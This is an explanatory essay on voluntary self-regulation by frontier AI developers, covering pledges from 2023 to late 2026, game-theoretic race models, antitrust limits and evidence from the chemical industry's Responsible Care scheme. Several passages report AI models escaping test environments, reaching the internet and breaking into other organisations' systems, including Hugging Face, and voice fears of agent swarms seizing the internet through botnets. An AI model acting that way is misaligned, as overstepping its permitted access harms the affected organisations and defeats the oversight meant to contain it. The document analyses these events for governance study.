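# Industry self-regulation in AI development: how well it works and what it misses

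## What industry self-regulation is and how it governs AI companies

In industry self-regulation, companies write rules for their own conduct, monitor compliance and enforce the rules, either individually or through a common body. Newspapers, advertisers, stockbrokers and film studios have all worked under some version of it. Supporters usually argue that people who run a business understand it better than officials do and can change rules faster than a legislature can. Critics usually object that the people writing the rules are also burdened by them.

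In AI, self-regulation matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States, where most of them are based, has no general federal law on the safety of their models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president opposed to legislation. Most of the limits on these companies are therefore voluntary commitments.

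"Self-regulation" covers very different arrangements. In the weakest form, a single company publishes a policy, judges its own compliance and rewrites the policy when it likes. Under a common code, several companies make identically worded promises, so outsiders can compare them, but nobody is responsible for checking compliance. A stronger form is an industry body with staff and the power to impose sanctions. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation, for example, can order a member newspaper to print a correction and fine it up to £1 million. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body makes and enforces the rules, while a government agency approves them and can overrule it. American stockbrokers are regulated this way, by a body that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under direct regulation, which is no longer self-regulation, the government writes the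 rules and sends its own inspectors, as aviation authorities do before a new airliner may carry passengers.

In practice, the line between self-regulation and government regulation is not always clear. A government that invites companies to a meeting and publishes their promises is involved, but it has not regulated them. Most AI pledges since 2023 came about in roughly this way.

Any self-regulatory regime has to set rules, enrol the companies that ought to follow them, monitor their conduct, punish breaches, and revise the rules as the industry changes. Doing four of these well doesn't make up for neglecting the fifth. For example, strict penalties have no effect on a company that never joined, and a well-drafted rule achieves little if nobody can tell when a company breaks it.

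### The pledges from 2023 to mid-2026

The first common code for frontier developers dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), 15 companies had made the commitments by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, with outside experts taking part, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The government gave no agency the task of enforcing the commitments, and outside researchers later scored the companies on them.

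Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its members pool research and draft common practices. The Forum cannot inspect or fine its members, so it does much less than a body like the press regulator.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries each agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The agreement is shared, but each company writes its own policy and sets its own thresholds, so the rules can differ from one company to another. California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives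 part of the agreement legal force.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary federal review. The pledge that is now central to the American regime followed three months later.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Over the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other people's computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic and notes that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

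On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Some later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Much of the press calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

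The text is short, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces nearly all of it. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each signatory then undertakes to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents.
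2. An internal team. Its job is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company deals with whatever they find.

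This design resembles the way large companies check their books, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. But accounting standards come from outside the company, and an auditor can fail a set of accounts for departing from them. Here, the second and third layers check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An honest auditor could therefore examine weak controls and correctly report that they work as intended.

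Measured against the five jobs, the Joint Commitment sets rules, but in general terms. Six companies signed it, though not Microsoft or Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments. It provides for observation at three levels, one of which is the board. For revision, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable, and they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

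The agreement sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Asked about oversight, Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, which is the old argument that an industry understands its own technology better than outsiders do. He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Those agencies may be enough to handle criminals and spies, but it is unclear what would happen to a signatory that skipped its audit. Trump also suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

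People immediately disagreed about how much the companies had given up. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the pact "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the pact as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but found that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

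Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. A promise to continue existing practices requires little change. It may still be worth having, because a company that has signed a common text alongside its rivals and the president will find it harder to drop a practice quietly. But the Joint Commitment should not be credited with every audit that takes place after it.

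The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
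| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check on compliance |

Deadlines make a vague promise easier to test. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. However, the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting. The standards due in January are internal, so the six companies may well produce six different versions. As Stan notes, all of it remains voluntary. The task force can summon executives and publish what they agreed to, which is more attention than the 2023 commitments provided for. Supervised self-regulation would also require an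 agency that can reject a company's standards as too weak, which no agency can do under a voluntary pledge.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest and loosest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In September 2026 King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. After confidential discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts conferences on transatlantic policy, published ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), summarises the themes: AI should serve humans and the environment, developers should be prudent at the frontier, humans should remain accountable, AI should create opportunities in work and education, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly.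 The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

It isn't clear that the companies signed anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation lists the same companies, along with Amazon, as participants who helped develop the principles. The foundation ran the process, so its wording deserves more weight, and helping to draft a statement of values doesn't necessarily commit a company to acting on it.

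Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the principles carry no penalties, but suggests that critics could later quote them back at the companies. Critics would need to identify a breach, though, and a failure of prudence at the frontier is much harder to identify than a failure to hire an auditor by 31 December. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch that engineers now have to turn the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

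### Visible behaviour and operational practice

How much these pledges can achieve depends on who can see whether a company keeps them. Visible behaviour is what outsiders can observe: released models, their outputs, published reports and public statements. Operational practice is what happens inside the company, including training runs, test environments, security, staffing, release decisions and the company's own use of its models.

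Suppose a company releases an AI model that is good at breaking into computers. If a customer asks it to attack a hospital's network, it should refuse. Anyone with an account can check that it does, and a journalist who gets it to comply can report it. Before the release, the company's staff ran the same model in a test environment to measure how well it could hack, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. Customers can't tell from using the product whether that environment was cut off from the internet, because the released model refuses either way.

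The incidents of 2026 were hidden failures of this kind. The Claude models in Mascellino's account reached the internet from evaluation environments, then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before one of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. The public learned of the warnings because someone showed the emails to the newspaper.

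A company can publish an account of some of its operational practice, but readers then see only what it chose to describe. This matters a great deal for self-regulation because, when a pledge carries no formal penalty, the main sanction left is embarrassment, which depends on people knowing what the company did. On paper, the Joint Commitment covers internal practice, since its first layer applies to training as well as deployment. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish those reports, so outsiders may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

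## Why companies limit themselves, and how competition undoes it

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment although no law required them to. Companies in other industries have also accepted voluntary limits, usually for some mix of three motives: to protect a reputation they share with their rivals, to prevent a stricter law, and to win over customers, staff or insurers. These motives affect which rules get written. A race to build the most capable model works against all three motives.

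### A shared reputation

If outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, an accident at either hurts both. King, Lenox and Barnett called this shared good name a "reputation commons", after the common pasture that any one farmer can ruin by overgrazing. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* collects evidence that the losses can be large. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety body described each plant operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

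Barnett and King found that, among American chemical companies, an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry than before it. This harm shrank once the industry had set up a self-regulatory programme, Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. This is good for shareholders but not necessarily for people who live near the plants, because public concern can fall without the plants becoming safer.

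The same motive appears in AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urges every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models had happened to it. At the White House signing, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed building public confidence that the technology works as intended. Companies that mainly want to protect a shared reputation will write rules against the kind of accident that makes the news. The Joint Commitment's clause about models hacking other systems fits this pattern. But they have little reason to write rules about risks that nobody outside has noticed, because those risks don't damage anyone's reputation.

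A shared reputation also invites free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry as a whole. As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs a company $60 million and spares the industry an expected $240 million in lost trust, spread evenly over six companies. A company that takes the precaution alone gets back only $40 million, so it has no financial reason to act. If all six followed a rule requiring the precaution, each would pay $60 million and gain $240 million, but each would still prefer that only the others followed it.

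### Heading off a stricter law

People who want a new law have to organise, learn the details and lobby for it, which takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, theorise that companies can therefore restrain themselves just enough that a campaign no longer seems worth the trouble. The voluntary rule can then be weaker than the law it prevents. The restraint may still be real. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

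*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments that presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

If this motive dominates, one would expect companies to write rules just strict enough to satisfy the people who might otherwise demand a law, to care a lot about getting every major company to sign up, and to announce the rules when legislation looks most likely. Most of the major companies took part in the White House ceremony, and the polls beforehand were bad for the industry. However, Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed legislation, so the companies didn't have to offer much. The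 theory also implies that a voluntary programme will weaken once the threat of a law recedes, unless something else sustains it.

While some companies try to avoid a law, one that already takes an expensive precaution may want Congress to require it of every company, since its rivals would then have to pay for it too.

### Customers, staff and insurers

Restraint can benefit the company that adopts it. A bank choosing between two AI models may prefer the developer with better security, and an insurer could charge less to cover a company that documents its controls. The best account of how restraint helps with hiring is in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter. He writes that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those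 companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the process a "race to the top".

This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and it is hard to know how many practices spread this way rather than for other reasons. It also depends on who chooses. Customers will pay for a model that keeps their data private and doesn't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers. So private gain should produce rules about reliability and security, and certificates and published policies that buyers can compare.

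Staff are different because they see how the company operates day to day. An engineer who knows that a test environment isn't properly isolated can object, resign or refuse to join, even if the company publishes nothing. For rules about what happens inside a company, the labour market may therefore be the most useful private pressure. But the OpenAI emails described earlier show executives pressing ahead after staff had objected, so this pressure is not always enough.

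Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads the industry, but leading also makes everyone move faster.

### Keeping a promise when cheating pays

A company may sincerely want a common rule and still be tempted to break it. Economists usually study this problem with a repeated game. Suppose two developers have promised each other to keep up some costly safety practice. The payoffs below are illustrations, in arbitrary units per round:

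| | Payoff to each company |
|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3 |
| One cheats while the other keeps the promise | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other |
| Both cheat | 1 |

If the companies play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, a company thinking of cheating has to consider that its rival may cheat from the next round onward. The weight it gives to those later rounds depends on its discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A company with a δ of 0.9 gives future profits much more weight than one with a δ of 0.1.

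Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5, so companies keep restraining themselves without outside enforcement. This is the best theoretical case for self-regulation, and it is a decent one for many industries. Newspapers and chemical companies, for example, expect to be dealing with the same rivals in ten years.

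In AI, some executives and investors believe that whoever builds a sufficiently capable system first may stay ahead permanently. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each round carries a 25% chance that the leader wins for good and the game ends. A company then has a 75% chance of reaching the next round, so its discount factor falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Keeping the promise is worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so restraint breaks down even though both companies are as patient as before. This calculation leaves out the prize for winning, which makes cheating more tempting still if it raises a company's chance of being the leader when the game ends.

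Slow detection has a similar effect. If a rival takes two rounds to notice cheating, the cheater collects 5 twice, and the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A company with a discount factor of 0.6 would then cheat even if no company could win permanently. This is one reason promises about operational practice are harder to sustain than promises about visible behaviour.

When the threat of retaliation by rivals is too weak, a penalty can take its place. The penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the probability of getting caught. For example, if a company would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test and has a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than $200 million / 0.2 = $1 billion. At $500 million, the expected loss would be only $100 million, and skipping the test would still be profitable. If inspections raised the chance of detection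 to 80%, any penalty above $250 million would be enough. These figures are also illustrative, but in general, the better a company can hide a practice, the larger the penalty has to be. The Joint Commitment sets no penalty, so with a 20% chance of detection, embarrassment and lost business would have to cost the company more than $1 billion.

### Racing to be first

The 25% chance above was an assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how much safety competitors will give up to win the race.

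In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

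When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by an amount proportional to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also raises the risk of disaster, which the team causes only if it wins, with probability 1/*n*. The gain equals the expected harm when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and suffer the consequences of its own recklessness, while the benefit of cutting safety stays the same.

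The formulas give the following risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and μ = 2, a setting in which raw capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies, so the risk levels mean nothing on their own, but the comparisons between them are more interesting. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Adding teams raises the risk in nearly every case. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners then, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more teams. But at an enmity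 of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only where the risk with two teams is already down to about 5%.

Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it takes a 90% risk of disaster, because any more caution would let the runner-up overtake it. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less safe than knowing only one's own, depending on the model's settings, and it can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

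AI companies still have reason to share some information. The teams in this model choose only once and have no agreement to break, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment in response to each other. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. So knowing whether a rival is keeping its word helps to prevent a race, but knowing how strong the rival is may provoke one, and the two kinds of information are hard to separate. An auditor who publishes how far a company's best internal model has advanced, for example, reveals both.

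### The dispute over speed

Rich companies can afford the cost of most safety rules, but a rule about speed slows them down when they are competing on speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* made the argument about such rules public in September 2026.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also fears that more capable models could repeat the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too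 weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

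Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to the proposal coming from Anthropic. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every company to the same rate preserves their current ranking, which benefits the leader. This objection gives the other companies a reason to distrust a limit that Anthropic designed, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

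Zuckerberg opposes delay outright. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his argument that holding back a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. If he is right about the month, a slowdown confined to American companies would be dangerous. His argument is weaker against a limit that also bound China, though nobody has such an agreement to offer. The claim is also very strong, because it implies that the lead is small enough for a month's delay to erase, and companies lose months for all sorts of ordinary reasons.

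Jensen Huang of Nvidia denies that safety and innovation conflict. He is surely right about some precautions, since a model that does what its users ask is both safer and a better product. But testing takes time. If a company needs two months to check a trained model for dangerous behaviour, it must either delay the release or put the model out before the checks are finished. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies in the race, so it has less to gain from a slowdown than most.

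Fudenberg and Koh argue that whether companies could slow down without a law depends on how dangerous the race is to the companies themselves. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, restraint is stable but mutual racing is not. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In that middle range, a public agreement could help just by changing those expectations.

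"Low" here means low for the companies, which in the basic model count only their own lost profits. A risk that shareholders would accept may be far too high for everyone else. In the model, the leader also eventually pauses while the company behind keeps racing until it catches up. That would answer Karpf's complaint, but a leader about to go public would find pausing hard to explain to investors.

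Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the same conflict. In the model, three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Each racing company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and each month it saves improves its odds of winning the market. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together.

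These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then fits the strength of the competition to produce that result. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. Comparing one company's restraint with everyone's is more useful. If a single company slows almost to a stop, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. That is more than sceptics of unilateral restraint might expect, but the company would have to give up nearly all of its research to achieve it.

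Safety rules without a speed limit have a different problem, because companies can use part of the added safety to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to 54%, but the companies also move more computing power into research. Gan applies this to the Joint Commitment, which doesn't limit speed, and concludes that its audits could reduce risk without slowing the race. Basu summarizes the terms of the White House deal as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

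### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

In the United States, leading AI developers that wanted to slow down together would first need legal advice, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, regardless of the companies' intentions. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

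An agreement that no company will release its next model before June looks a lot like a restriction on output, while an agreement on how to test models for dangerous capabilities looks more like an ordinary technical standard. Gan notes that the Department of Justice applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That gives companies some room to cooperate on safety methods, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on a pace. According to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited by Gan, even the Joint Commitment's promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei calls some of the coordination he wants "legally challenging" and says it will need government support.

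Antitrust law also weakens enforcement. Barnett and King observe that in many industries it forbids a central body from controlling and sanctioning its members, so self-regulation tends to be decentralised. If an AI industry body punished a member for training too fast by cutting off its access to chips, it would be organising a boycott of a competitor, a classic antitrust violation.

American law clearly allows a company to slow down on its own, which is the least effective kind of restraint in Gan's model. It is unclear whether the law allows the most effective kind, an agreement between companies to slow down together. Congress could fix this by exempting such agreements or by setting a legal limit on the pace of development. With an exemption, companies that meet to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss what to charge for them. Gan suggests keeping agreements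 on safety and research speed separate from any on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If Congress set the limit itself, companies would no longer have to trust one another, but this would be government regulation rather than self-regulation.

### Which promises self-interest supports

Self-interest restrains companies best when a precaution is cheap, a breach shows quickly, and the company that skips the precaution suffers most of the damage. Protecting model weights from theft is a fair example, since a stolen model is a loss to its owner. Another is making sure a released model refuses to attack a hospital, which any journalist can test. Companies would probably keep many promises of this kind without a regulator.

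Isolating a test environment from the internet is a harder case. It costs little compared with training a model, but it can delay an imminent release by days, and outsiders rarely notice when a company skips it. The incidents of summer 2026 gave every frontier developer a reason to take more care. Whether that lasts will depend on how long people remember them, or on whether someone keeps checking.

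Slowing down is even harder. A company that slows down gives up its place in the race, it could gain a lot by secretly breaking the agreement, and the law may forbid it from punishing a rival that cheats. A company that loses the race may also have no later chance to retaliate. The size of the possible harm doesn't solve this either, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. A disaster that bankrupts its developer causes the company the same financial loss whether or not it also kills a million strangers.

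## Who joins voluntary schemes, and whether members behave better

Self-interest also determines which companies join a scheme. In the best-studied case, the American chemical industry, dirtier companies were more likely to join, even though careful companies already do most of what the rules require. Joining doesn't seem to have made the dirtier companies cleaner, but it may have made them safer for a while.

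### Why a bad company might want to join

A voluntary scheme suffers from adverse selection when the companies it attracts behave worse than those that stay out. Companies that join an industry code of conduct can advertise that they follow it. Outsiders can't see inside the members' plants, so they give every member about the same credit. That credit is worth more to a company with a bad record, which has more lawsuits, protests and inspections to fear. If nobody checks members or expels them, a bad company can get the credit without changing anything.

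In a hypothetical example, expulsion can determine which companies join. Membership costs $5 million a year in dues and paperwork. The good name it brings is worth $3 million to a clean company and $12 million to a dirty one, but following the code would cost the dirty company another $20 million. If the scheme never expels anyone, the dirty company joins, ignores the code and gains $7 million. The clean company would lose $2 million by joining, so it stays out. If the scheme expels members that ignore the code, membership costs the dirty company $25 million, so it stays out. Membership then becomes evidence of care, and if that raises its value to the clean company to $8 million, the clean company joins.

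King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare membership to insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. This protection can also make a company perform worse after it joins, because it has less reason to pay for precautions once membership has eased the pressure on it. Economists call this moral hazard. But King and Lenox also suggest that poor performers may join because they have the most to learn from other members. A scheme with many poor performers could therefore still be working, provided they improve.

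### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care code and required every member to follow it.

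The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no specific performance targets. For example, it called for ongoing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

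Members gave little help to outsiders who tried to check on them. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, called 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question.

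King and Lenox could study the programme anyway because the government already collected the data they needed. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases differed from that estimate.

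About 9% of the companies belonged in 1990. Members tended to be larger, better known, more focused on chemicals and dirtier. The study's coefficients imply that a company with the average chance of belonging would have had about a 12% chance if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than comparable plants, and about a 20% chance if it worked in a branch of the industry that was one standard deviation dirtier. So there was adverse selection, but much of it came from companies in inherently dirty businesses rather than from unusually careless ones. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

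The study found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In the simpler version of the analysis, members improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant in a second test, which compared each company with its own past. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it can easily miss a real effect. Concluding that members did not improve faster is therefore safer than concluding that they improved more slowly.

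The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large reductions under Responsible Care even if the programme hadn't caused them. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates how useful the programme was.

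### More pollution but fewer accidents

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. A programme will look less effective than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, and more effective than it is if they join because they were about to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by looking for an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes a company to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

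Researchers used conditions at a company's other plants to test whether membership affects pollution. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow can now meet the scheme's code more cheaply, so it is more likely to join, and joining covers its Louisiana plant too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect the Louisiana plant, so if plants like that one tend to pollute more when their owners face such pressure elsewhere, membership is a likely cause.

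The method would give misleading results if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, but that would make membership look better than it is. It would be more serious if a company under pressure in one state moved its dirtiest production to another, because membership would then look harmful when it wasn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used instruments that don't depend on a company's other plants, such as whether it belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

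A study published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership in a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis. The exact figure depends on the method, but neither the draft nor the published study found that the average member became cleaner.

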